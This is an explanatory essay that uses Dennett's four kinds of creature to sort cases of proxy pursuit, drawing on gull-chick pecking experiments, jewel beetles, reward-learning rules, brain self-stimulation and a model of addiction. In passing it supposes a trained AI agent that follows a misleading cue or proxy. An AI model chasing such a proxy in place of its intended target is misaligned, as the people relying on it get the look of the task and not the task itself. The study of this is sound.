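# Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian creatures: how each pursues evolved proxies, and where trained AI systems fit

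## Dennett's four kinds of creature and what a proxy is

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) sorted creatures into four kinds by how they arrive at good behaviour. Darwinian creatures inherit fixed behaviour shaped by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test actions in their heads before taking them. Gregorian creatures think with tools that others made, especially words. Dennett called this the Tower of Generate-and-Test because at each level one process generates candidate behaviours and another selects among them.

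Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but no animal can perceive how many descendants it will have. It responds to proxies, which are signals that went along with survival and reproduction in its ancestors' environment. A proxy can stop tracking survival and reproduction, and what happens then depends a good deal on which of Dennett's four kinds of creature the animal is.

For most of the history of animal taste, sweetness was a proxy for energy, because sweet food contained sugar. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy.

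A Darwinian creature's nervous system is wired so that a sweet taste triggers swallowing. The creature will keep swallowing saccharin for the rest of its life, and only a change in the wiring of later generations can correct the mistake. An exaggerated sweetness, which animal behaviour researchers call a supernormal stimulus, might draw an even stronger response.

Sweetness acts as a reward for a Skinnerian creature. If it happens to press a lever and gets a sweet drop, it presses again. It can learn actions this way that none of its ancestors performed. But because the sweet taste determines which actions it repeats, it can also learn to press for saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy.

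A Popperian creature can use sweetness to judge actions before it takes them. Without pressing the lever, it can imagine two paths, one of which ends at a tree of ripe figs, and be attracted by the imagined figs.

A Gregorian creature has recipes, refineries and nutrition labels. It can boil sap down to a syrup sweeter than any fruit. It can also read that a sweet drink contains no calories and buy it for that reason, getting the proxy, sweetness, without the calories it used to indicate. Or it can start pursuing the number on the label, which is a new proxy that can fail in its own ways.

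### Target, proxy, reinforcer, evaluator

The *target* is what the shaping process selected for. In natural selection, the target is reproduction. In dog training, it might be a task done as the trainer intended. For natural selection, which has no intentions, "target" is shorthand for the effect that made some variants outlast others.

A *proxy* is a cue or signal that tracked the target while the behaviour was taking shape, and that the agent responds to or pursues. It may no longer track the target. A chemical that reliably accompanies ripe fruit is not a proxy if no animal can taste or smell it, because no animal can then respond to it.

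A *reinforcer* is an event that makes the action before it more likely to recur. Sweetness is a proxy for all four creatures above, but it is a reinforcer only where it strengthens the behaviour that led to it. An *evaluator* is the part of an agent that scores outcomes, actual or imagined, as good or bad. It can react to the thought of a fig as well as to the sweetness of a real one.

### The argument from the law of effect

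The tower grew out of a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", which Dennett (1981) reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The law of effect, proposed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, is the principle that animals repeat actions that were followed by reward. Behaviourists had tried to build all of psychology on it, and by the 1970s most people thought they had failed. Dennett agreed, but thought they had been right about one important thing.

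Psychology has to explain intelligence without assuming an intelligent agent inside the head, because that agent's intelligence would need explaining too. Darwin's theory does this for design in nature by showing how blind variation and mechanical sorting can produce good design without intelligence. The law of effect also avoids presupposing intelligence. An animal starts with more or less arbitrary links between stimulus and response, and reinforcers make some of them recur while the rest die out.

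Dennett then described how natural selection could give rise to learning by reinforcement. His story begins with creatures that have only tropisms, which are fixed reactions like those behind a spider's web. He supposes that some of their descendants can change their behaviour during life. This flexibility is useful only if they can keep the good changes and drop the bad ones, so he also supposes that certain events inside the animal have an inborn power to strengthen whatever behaviour came just before. Mutants differ in which events have this power. Some have reinforcers that strengthen harmful acts, and others have useless ones. The survivors are the lucky few whose reinforcers mostly strengthen helpful acts.

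Dennett describes the lucky reinforcers as events inside the animal, of the kind that food, water, sex and good health normally set off. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had called the food itself the reinforcer. Dennett noted the difference in a footnote but declined to argue about it. The difference matters for proxies because if the reinforcer is an inner event that food normally causes, something other than food can cause it too, whereas only food would do if food itself were the reinforcer.

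A Skinnerian creature learns only from acts it has performed, which is slow, and some first attempts are fatal. People and monkeys do better, often settling on a sensible course of action without having tried it. Dennett proposed that such animals have a second environment inside them, a region of the brain that gives feedback on potential behaviour much as the outside world gives feedback on actual behaviour. He applied the mutant story to these inner environments too. Some would favour bad acts, some would make no difference, and a few would by and large favour good ones. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, he said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". He added that the outer environment hands over part of its selecting to something in the organism, "just as death had earlier delegated its selective function to ...".

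The essay also sketches a further step, in which learning reshapes the inner environment so that an individual gets better at learning. Dennett defined this step by language and culture only in the later version of the tower.

This shows only that minds could have come about this way. Dennett wanted the stronger conclusion that all genuine learning involves generating and testing. He reasoned that learning gives a system a design it did not have before, and that the information that singles out the new design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has not redesigned itself either, and whatever produced the old design is responsible for the new one. In the remaining cases, the old design only partly determines the new one, and something arbitrary determines the rest.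 Arbitrary additions will improve a design more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, so it needs a tester as well as a generator.

He supported this with the artificial intelligence research of the day, in which many programs had this two-part form. He compared a program that only follows fixed procedures to a creature that has only tropisms, because the programmer had already done the design work.

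Dennett called the argument intuitive and sketchy, and Godfrey-Smith (2018) raises a serious objection to it in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. He grants that selection has a kind of overall primacy but points to a form of learning that does not look like selection. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. The animal does not need to try or discard any actions to learn this. Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution probably produced this kind of learning before learning by trial and error. Older literature called this kind of learning instructive rather than selective.

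Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Balleine, Espinet and Gonzalez that shows how such learning can change a proxy. Rats first drank a sweetened drink flavoured with both orange and lime. Then they drank lime alone, which was unsweetened for some of them and sweet for others. Later, the rats that had tasted unsweetened lime preferred an orange drink more strongly than the other rats did. In everyday terms, they had worked out that the orange must have been the source of the sugar. Orange had become a proxy for sweetness, itself a proxy for energy, and the rats came to value it more on a day when they tasted no orange. Rewarded trial and error describes this poorly, so a creature can evidently acquire proxies in a way that has no level of its own in Dennett's tower.

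### The finished tower and its sources

Dennett developed the sketch into the four-part tower in two books, which Godfrey-Smith identifies as *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996).

Darwinian creatures, the lowest of the four kinds, vary through mutation and the reshuffling of genes, and the better designs survive when tested in the world. Skinnerian creatures have designs that are only partly fixed at birth, and "wired-in" reinforcers settle the rest. Dennett remarked that a creature with its wiring reversed, so that harm strengthened behaviour and benefit weakened it, would be doomed. These creatures are named after Skinner because he had stressed that conditioning continues the work of natural selection where inherited behaviour stops.

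A Popperian creature also has a filter that lets it reject the worst options before acting on them. Dennett insisted that the filter must contain accurate information about the world, or it would do no better than chance. It does not have to be a miniature copy of the world. A flight simulator lets trainee pilots make mistakes safely, but a book describing the emergencies they might face would provide some of the same benefit. The filter can also be crude. In one version Dennett described, it is just the body's reaction, such as nausea or fear, to the thought of doing something.

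A Gregorian creature stocks its inner environment with tools that other people designed. Richard Gregory, the British psychologist after whom Dennett named it, had observed that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a source of it, since whoever receives the scissors can reach a good solution faster and more safely. Words are the most important of these tools. They improve both the generator, which can produce more interesting candidates, and the tester.

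In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) called the tower an adaptation of earlier proposals, though he did not list them there. His original essay takes its account of generating and testing largely from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, and credits him. The phrase about hypotheses came from Popper. Godfrey-Smith traces it to a lecture of November 1977, but Dennett's essay was first published earlier, so Popper had probably put the thought into words before the lecture. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1974 that variation and selection are at work in every adaptive process. Godfrey-Smith mentions him as someone who defended the idea at around the same time, so he was not necessarily a source for Dennett. Some twenty years after his essay, Dennett also discovered that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had described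 a similar series of steps in 1973.

### Using the tower to sort proxies

Dennett built the tower to explain where intelligent behaviour comes from, not why it misfires. Using it to classify cases of proxy pursuit is an inference from his scheme. Two passages support that inference.

A Skinnerian creature judges its acts by wired-in reinforcers, which are inner events that natural selection made reinforcing because they usually accompanied something useful in ancestral conditions. These reinforcers are proxies, although the passage describing them doesn't use that term.

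The other concerns the bodily reactions that judge imagined acts. Dennett suggested that in simple Popperian creatures, immediate feelings of attraction or aversion rank the available options. He had already conceded in the 1990s that the body's accumulated wisdom might be out of date or shortsighted. When these reactions are out of date, they no longer track what they used to.

Dennett made the same point more abstractly in his 1975 essay. An inner selector is a mechanism, he wrote, so it can sort things only by their physical features. Its sorting improves behaviour only if those features normally go together with a useful function. Dennett was stating a condition for the selector to work, but the condition also implies a way it can fail. If the physical feature remains after the function has gone, the selector keeps sorting by the feature.

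Three questions follow, and they apply to any case of proxy pursuit. What process installed the proxy? What varies and undergoes testing? And what signal does the test read? For sweetness the answers run like this:

| Rung | What installed the proxy | What varies and undergoes testing | What the test reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Natural selection, over generations | Inherited designs | Survival and reproduction |
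| Skinnerian | Natural selection for the taste; reward for the learned cues that lead to it | Acts the creature performs | The sweet taste |
| Popperian | Natural selection and earlier learning, which shaped the evaluator | Acts the creature imagines | The evaluator's reaction to the expected taste |
| Gregorian | Other people, through words, recipes and labels, on top of the inherited taste | Plans and ideas, many of them borrowed | Whatever standard the culture supplies, such as a calorie count |

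The Darwinian row differs from the others because its test is survival and reproduction. A lineage that lived on saccharin would starve, so saccharin cannot replace sugar in the long run. The creature responds to a proxy, such as sweetness, but the test does not depend on one. For the other kinds of creature, the test also relies on a proxy. A merely Darwinian creature therefore repeats one mistake, while a Skinnerian creature can learn new ways of making it and a Popperian creature can plan them.

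We also need to ask these questions separately for each link in a chain. A rat presses a lever for a sweet taste, and sweetness once indicated energy. Reward installed the rat's interest in the lever, and natural selection installed its interest in the taste. Someone who asks only what installed "the proxy" will get two answers and may think they conflict. The agent doesn't have to be alive, so the same questions make sense for a trained AI system, provided somebody knows enough about its training to answer them.

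### Exclusive and nested readings

Godfrey-Smith points out that Dennett's categories work whether they are treated as exclusive or nested. If they are exclusive, each creature belongs to only one kind, so an animal that starts to learn from reward stops being Darwinian. If they are nested, the animal is both Darwinian and Skinnerian. He thinks Dennett mostly, though perhaps not always, wrote as if the kinds were exclusive. Godfrey-Smith prefers to nest them and says "merely Darwinian" when he needs the contrast.

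Dennett's books support the nested reading more than that remark suggests. In them, he describes Skinnerian creatures as a subset of Darwinian ones, and he classes human beings as Darwinian and Skinnerian as well as Popperian because they have inherited wiring and respond to conditioning.

The nested reading is clearly better for studying proxies, because it treats each rung as a process that may lie behind a particular behaviour, so one can ask which process produced it. In a single afternoon, a person may gag at a smell, check a phone because checking has been rewarding before, plan a dinner and count its calories. The exclusive reading classes all four as the behaviour of a Gregorian creature, which does not distinguish between them. One can accept the nested reading without believing that the rungs always evolved in the same order, which Godfrey-Smith doubts for those above the Skinnerian.

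Dennett called the structure "outrageously oversimplified" but defended the simplification as necessary for an overview. He said the steps almost certainly do not correspond to clearly defined periods in evolutionary history, since different lineages took them unevenly and with overlaps. In his reply to Clatterbuck, he described the four creatures as "cartoons or caricatures" of actual minds, closer to a specification of what a mind can do than to an account of how it does it.

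Real animals can fall between Dennett's kinds. A rat that falls ill once after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. Dennett asked whether this makes the rat a Popperian creature, with an inner model of the world that it can quickly update. He concluded that the rat has an improvement with a Popperian rationale but only a crude substitute for a model, because it relies so heavily on linking illness to smell. The rat is easily tricked. An experimenter can put it off a wholesome meal by injecting it with a nauseating drug afterwards.

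## Fixed responses shaped by natural selection

A merely Darwinian creature's responses stay the same whatever happens to it, whereas a rat that falls ill after a meal changes what it eats. Nothing inside the Darwinian creature represents the target or the proxy. It has a detector that responds to certain physical features and is wired to trigger a movement. It "pursues" sweetness only in the sense that the taste triggers swallowing.

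The textbook case is the herring gull chick, which soon after hatching pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. We can explain the first peck without supposing that the chick wants food or knows what a parent is. But we can't confirm this explanation by watching the nest, because a chick that did recognise its parent and want a meal would peck in the same place. The spot, the parent and the food appear together in the nest, so an experiment is needed to separate them.

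### The dummy test

Biologists use dummies to test whether an animal's response is fixed. An experimenter first builds models that keep only one feature of the natural object, to find out which feature is the cue that triggers the response. She then makes that cue stronger than anything the animal would meet in nature. Finally, she lets the animal keep responding to a dummy that gives it nothing, and watches whether it stops. A fixed response should need only the cue, may well get stronger as the cue does, and should continue without any benefit. The same procedure would work on an AI agent that follows a misleading cue.

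Only the last result distinguishes a Darwinian creature from one that learns from reward. A strong response to an exaggerated cue is merely suggestive, because learning can produce it too.

### What makes a gull chick peck

In 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck reported an experiment in which they showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The model the chicks pecked most barely resembled a head. It was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it became one of the most famous supernormal stimuli.

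Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test their result statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes similar experiments on a closely related species. Ross-Smith put each chick in a cloth-covered tub, moved a model from side to side about 2 cm in front of it, and counted its pecks for 30 seconds, starting with the first peck.

She first compared real gull heads with models. Twenty chicks pecked an average of 17.1 times at the heads of recently dead gulls, 17.3 times at flat card cut-outs on sticks and 14.4 times at painted plastic casts, and the differences were not statistically significant. She then compared a card head with the red rod, using 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. They pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at the card head.

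To find out which feature of the rod was responsible, Ross-Smith added its features to the card head one at a time and tested 22 more incubator-hatched chicks:

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary card head | 10.4 |
| Bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 |
| Bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Red bill with a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Three white stripes across the spot | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

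Only one of the four added features, the white stripes, made a statistically clear difference. Lesser black-backed gulls have no white stripes on their bills, so it is hard to describe the rod as simply a stronger version of the parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the stripes worked by adding contrast.

They also proposed that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from underneath, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the bill's underside, which drew 16.2 pecks, no better than the ordinary side view. She found somewhat more support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Worms and insect larvae can be thin, reddish and ringed, and her chicks tended to choose food items that shared those features. If so, the rod may be a fairly ordinary cue for food rather than an exaggerated cue for a parent. She could not rule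 out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

When Tinbergen tested chicks with cardboard heads that had patches of different colours, they pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although biologists often cite the result as showing that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed the black patch's lead to his having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. When they showed the red model more often, as he had, it did not draw the most pecks, because the extra showings had reduced the chicks' interest in it. When they showed every model equally often, the red one drew the most pecks and the others kept their order.

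Tinbergen's correction went in the right direction, but he later described the version with equal showings as though he had performed it, which he never did. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reproduces the abstract of a separate essay in which ten Cate compared the data with Tinbergen's later accounts and found that the accounts drifted further from the data over the years. The evidence that herring gull chicks prefer a red patch is now better, but it comes more from the 2009 repetition than from the original experiment.

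### Beetles on beer bottles

Gull chicks in a laboratory lose a little energy by pecking at a rod, but the same kind of mistake can do much more harm in the wild. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male Australian jewel beetles trying to copulate with short brown beer bottles called stubbies. They suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the way its small bumps reflected light, much as a beetle's pitted surface does.

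After finding several male beetles on discarded bottles, the researchers placed four short beer bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes and that six males mounted bottles in total. The males "did not leave unless displaced by us". One male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

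The female beetles are larger than the males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. Before people began discarding bottles in the beetles' habitat, a male that flew toward big, brown, shiny things on the ground would usually have found a mate.

Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a response that once helped an animal now harms it because the environment has changed faster than the response. To be a trap, a bottle only has to resemble a female closely enough to trigger the response; it doesn't have to be a supernormal stimulus. To show that it was one, researchers would have to offer males a bottle and a female side by side and find that they preferred the bottle. The bottle's size makes that preference plausible, but four stubbies on their own can't show it or separate the effect of colour from that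 of shine.

The males' persistence is stronger evidence. They stayed on the bottles even though they got nothing from them, and even when staying harmed them. But half an hour is a short time, and the evidence would be stronger still if marked males kept returning to bottles over several days.

### Why the response has no upper limit

Suppose a chick's parents carry a cue whose strength is 1, 2 or 3, and the chick pecks five times for each unit, so it pecks 5, 10 or 15 times. Pecking more at stronger cues makes sense if weak cues often come from things that aren't parents, such as twigs or other chicks. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that natural variation in the size of the spot strongly affected how intensely real chicks begged.

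Now give the chick a dummy of strength 6. The same rule produces 30 pecks, twice as many as any parent receives. To see why selection has not prevented this, write the average value of a rule to the chick as

W = Σ p(s) × v(s, R(s))

Here p(s) is the share of encounters in which the cue has strength s, R(s) is the number of pecks the chick makes, and v is how much those pecks add to or subtract from its eventual number of offspring. Suppose a second chick makes the same pecks at strengths 1, 2 and 3 but ignores anything stronger. The two chicks differ only at strengths above 3, which never occur in nature, so p(s) is zero there and the difference adds nothing to the sum. Both chicks therefore have the same expected number of offspring, and selection does not act against the one that would peck 30 times at a dummy. If ignoring stronger cues requires any extra wiring, the second chick does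 slightly worse.

The result changes if strong cues do occur and responding to them harms the chick. Suppose a share q of encounters involve a misleading cue of strength 6, each response to one lowers the chick's fitness by c, and having an upper limit on the response lowers fitness by k per encounter. Selection favors the limit when qc is greater than k. If c is 10 and k is 0.1, more than one encounter in a hundred must involve a misleading cue. Selection can then produce a bounded preference, in which the response rises with the cue up to a point and falls beyond it.

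But such a limit can evolve only if inherited variation produces it. Ross-Smith gives the example of the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The cuckoo chick's large, colourful mouth and intense calls may stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do, though researchers disagree about this. If so, hosts have encountered a harmful supernormal stimulus in nature, and many still feed the cuckoo chick. The hosts' own chicks also beg with open mouths and loud calls, so a rule that rejected strong begging might make a parent neglect its hungriest offspring.

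A preference for a middle range also doesn't show that selection penalised the extremes. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods of seven widths between 1 and 12 mm. Pecking peaked at about 18.6 pecks for rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest and 15.7 for the thickest. Chicks may have trouble seeing a 1 mm rod or hitting it with their beaks, which could explain the drop for thin rods even if selection never acted against pecking at thin objects.

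### How experience can mislead the test

The feeding instinct of gull chicks is less fixed than the textbook account suggests. In *How an Instinct is Learned*, Hailman (1969) studied how the chicks feed and concluded that the instinct is not fully developed at birth and that the chick's experience strongly affects how it develops.

Ross-Smith reviews evidence that experience changes what gull chicks peck at. Within three days of hatching, a black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwakes pecked at the same things as kittiwake chicks. Experimenters could train chicks to prefer a model of another species' head by feeding them after they pecked at it, but this worked only with models that inexperienced chicks already pecked at sometimes. By five or six days old, laughing gull chicks that had repeatedly seen a model head and got no food from it pecked at it much less than chicks of the same age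 that had never seen it.

Those laughing gulls seem to fail the last part of the dummy test, because they stopped responding to something that gave them nothing. But a response can also fade through habituation, in which an animal reacts less to anything harmless it meets repeatedly, whether or not it is rewarded. Habituation probably explains why Tinbergen's chicks lost interest in the red model. An experiment could distinguish habituation from learning about reward by showing two groups of chicks the same model equally often and feeding only one group after its pecks. Habituation is enough to explain the decline if both groups slow down equally, but if only the unfed chicks slow down, they have learned something about whether pecking brings food.

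Behavior can also improve with age without learning. Ross-Smith notes that pecking becomes more accurate over the first three or four days even in chicks kept in the dark.

The exaggeration part of the test can also mislead, because of *peak shift*. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings reward and a similar one doesn't, it may respond most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more.

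Suppose a chick gets food from a bill with cue strength 3 and none from a neighbour's bill with strength 2. Being fed attracts it to strength 3 and, less strongly, to similar strengths: 8 units at strength 2, 10 at 3, 8 at 4, 4 at 5 and 1 at 6. Going unfed makes it reluctant to peck at strength 2 and, less so, at similar strengths: 8 units at 2, 6 at 3, 2 at 4 and none beyond that. The chick's overall tendency to peck is the attraction minus the reluctance, which gives 0, 4, 6, 4 and 1 for strengths 2 to 6. It pecks most at strength 4, though no bill of that strength has ever fed it.

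In an animal's behaviour, peak shift looks like an inherited preference for a supernormal stimulus. Some researchers think the two are essentially the same phenomenon, and Ross-Smith suggests treating them as points on a continuum that differ in how much they depend on experience. That difference is the important one for deciding which of Dennett's processes produced a behaviour. A preference produced by peak shift depends on the animal's own history of reward, so a different history would have produced a different preference. Training can help distinguish the two. If food comes with the weaker of two cues and not with the stronger, peak shift should move the preference towards even weaker cues, whereas an inherited preference for strong cues would work against the training.

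Learning is easier to rule out in animals that have no relevant experience. Tinbergen and Perdeck took chicks from nests once they had dried off after hatching, when some might already have been fed from a parent's bill, so their results leave a little room for learning. Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched chicks had never been fed from any bill and still preferred the rod, so peak shift can't explain their preference. The equivalent test for the jewel beetles would be to raise males away from females and then show them a bottle.

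It is reasonable to conclude that a gull chick's first pecks are Darwinian and that learning soon begins to change what it pecks at. The nested reading of Dennett's tower allows for both, but the result of a dummy test then applies only to the behaviour and age tested.

### What can correct a fixed response

When a response really is fixed, the quickest way to correct its errors is to change the environment. If people stop leaving beer bottles by the road, the male beetles' rule for finding females works again, even though the beetles haven't changed.

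Otherwise, correcting the error takes further selection, which requires that some males already ignore bottles and pass this trait on. Suppose 1 per cent of males ignore bottles, sons inherit the trait from their fathers, and the other males waste enough time on bottles to leave 20 per cent fewer sons. The ratio of resistant to susceptible males then starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a quarter each generation, so resistant males become the majority after 21 generations. Throughout that time, spending a morning on one bottle makes a susceptible male no less likely to land on the next.

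## Behaviour learned from reward

Unlike the jewel beetles, an animal that learned from reward would gradually give up on beer bottles if nothing about them was rewarding. But natural selection determined what the animal finds rewarding, and the animal can't change that by trial and error. If it found the feel of smooth glass rewarding, it would get better at finding bottles with practice.

A Skinnerian creature therefore has two layers of proxy. The first is its inherited reinforcers, and the second is the things it learns to value because they come before those reinforcers, such as pressing a lever or hearing the feeder click.

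### How experience attaches value

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the animal currently attaches to an action, r is the reward the action brings this time, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the value. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. Psychologists call r − V, the gap between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected, the *prediction error*. Reinforcement learning in AI uses versions of the same rule.

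Suppose a rat has never pressed a lever, so V is 0. Each press brings a sweet drop with r = 1, and α is 0.2. The first press raises V to 0.2. The second adds a fifth of the remaining 0.8, raising V to 0.36, and the third adds a fifth of the remaining 0.64, raising it to 0.488. The steps shrink as V approaches 1, and learning stops when the rat fully expects the drop. If the drops then stop after the third press, r falls to 0 and the same rule lowers V to 0.39 after one more press and 0.312 after two.

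Now sweeten the drops with saccharin. If they taste the same, r is still 1 and V climbs exactly as before, because nothing in the rule refers to energy. When a lever stops delivering sweet drops, V is wrong about r, and a few more presses correct it. With saccharin, r is wrong about the food, and more presses only make V a better estimate of a misleading quantity. (A real rat has other reinforcers, including the effects of food in its gut, so saccharin may not fool it for as long as this suggests.)

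A cue that has gained value can also serve as the reward for something earlier. If a light regularly comes on before the drop and has reached a value of 0.488, an act that merely turns on the light gains about 0.098 in value the first time, even without a drop. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011), in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, tested this with rats that poked their noses into a hole for cocaine, a drug that imitates the internal effects of something useful. A visual cue always came with the cocaine. Later the rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no cocaine. After 24 sessions of cocaine they pressed it more than a lever that did nothing, but after three sessions they did not.

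### Rats that worked for an electric current

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure and pressed a button to give it brief pulses of current. The rat kept going back to where it had received the last pulse, according to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they compared three hours when the lever worked with half an hour when it did nothing, and found that rats kept pressing for current in some brain regions and avoided it in others, while in still others it made no difference.

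Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that once rats had got used to the box, they pressed the pedal at most five times an hour without current. With current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid to reach the next pedal, even though it gave them more painful foot shocks than rats deprived of food for 24 hours would endure for a meal.

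The current reinforced pressing even though it met no need. This contradicted many psychologists' belief that a reward is only the easing of a need, such as hunger. If they had been right, a reinforcer could hardly differ from what the animal needs, because only meeting a need would reinforce anything. In a footnote, Dennett distinguished food as the reinforcer from the inner event that food normally sets off. Olds produced an inner event with no food in the box, and that was enough to reinforce pressing. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), Skinner welcomed the discovery as a step towards the physiology of reinforcement, though he noted "puzzling differences" from behaviour reinforced with food.

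One of those differences is that a rat eventually stops eating, whereas rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, kept pressing the lever until they were exhausted. With electrodes further forward, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session still pressed only 1,000 times when it had 24 hours. At some sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and Olds inferred that the current there excited cells that normally carry the effect of food. The pressing at those sites is the clearest case of an animal pursuing a signal without the thing it stood for. Where hunger made no difference, it is harder to say what the signal stood for.

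Olds used a maze with the pedal at the far end to check whether the rats were pursuing the current or whether it simply forced their legs down again. On the first run of each day, before any current, the rats took over 100 seconds on average to run the maze on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three days. They had learned where to go and were acting on something they remembered. The maze doesn't show whether they also foresaw the current. Testing that requires outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward worthless and watches whether the animal stops working for it at once.

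### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, without an electrode. By the 1990s neuroscientists had evidence that brief bursts of dopamine signal the prediction error. The bursts follow an unexpected reward, but once the animal has learned that a cue precedes the reward, they follow the cue instead.

In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen to the learning rule if a drug produced some of that signal directly. Leaving out his terms for delay and for later rewards, the prediction error δ for a drug becomes

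δ = max(r − V + D, D)

and V rises by αδ each time. D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes by itself. While V is below r, the surge is a small addition to an ordinary error. Once V passes r, the ordinary error would turn negative and pull V back down, but δ can't fall below D. Learning never stops, because no value of V makes the error zero.

Redish's simulations gave the drug a reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. With α = 0.2, the first dose produces an error of 1.025 and raises V to 0.205. The error on the second is 1 − 0.205 + 0.025 = 0.82, which brings V to 0.369. On the third it is 0.656, and V reaches 0.5. Food with the same reward of 1 makes a useful comparison:

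| Times received | Value of food | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 17 | 0.977 | 1.002 |
| 217 | 1.000 | 2.002 |

The two are almost the same for the first few doses. From the eighteenth on, each dose adds 0.005 to V and nothing lowers it again, so by dose 217 the drug's V exceeds that of a food reward twice as large as the drug's own. With saccharin, V is still an accurate estimate of the reward, though the reward is misleading, but in Redish's model V no longer estimates the reward at all, so the animal chooses the drug over things it would find more rewarding.

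The model reproduces some familiar facts about addiction. Drug use falls when the price rises, but less than the use of ordinary rewards does, and a large enough alternative, such as money, can still lead people to forgo cocaine. Redish thought it highly unlikely that the values grow without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated animals behaved much as before.

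*Blocking* provides a sharper test. Once one cue fully predicts a reward, an animal usually learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because no prediction error is left to learn from. Holland, Asem and colleagues found that a lever whose appearance already signalled food completely blocked rats from learning about a sound. If cocaine always produces an error of at least D, a second cue should gain value even when the first already predicts the drug.

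Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, trained two groups of rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine. For five sessions, one group heard a tone with each injection and the other got no cue. Both groups then got the tone and a light together for five more sessions. Finally, the rats could press a lever that turned on the light. The rats that had started without a cue kept pressing it, but those that had already learned the tone did not. Learning about the tone had blocked learning about the light, as it does when the reward is food. Redish had predicted that this blocking would not occur with cocaine.

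How badly this damages the model depends on the size of the surge. With the figures above, the light would gain 0.005 per injection, or 0.05 after ten injections and 0.5 after a hundred. A very small surge could go undetected in an experiment of this length, but it would also take a very long time to produce an addiction, so defending the model this way makes it less useful. The evidence from other drugs is less one-sided, since *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* reported no blocking with nicotine in high-responding rats.

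Drugs might also impair the learning that lowers an action's value. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in rats that had taken cocaine and found that the neurons failed to go quiet when an expected reward didn't arrive. In the learning rule, that silence is the negative error that lowers V, so an animal without it would keep valuing an action that no longer brought reward. This could happen even if blocking worked normally. By then Redish had widened his account in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), which treated addiction as something that can arise from several faults in how animals make decisions.

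### Superstitious pigeons and misbehaving raccoons

An animal can also learn the wrong lesson from a good reward. In *"Superstition" in the pigeon* (1948), Skinner described putting hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder offered grain at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed odd routines. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner reasoned that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the grain arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. One bird learned to hop from foot to foot, and after the grain stopped coming, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it largely stopped.

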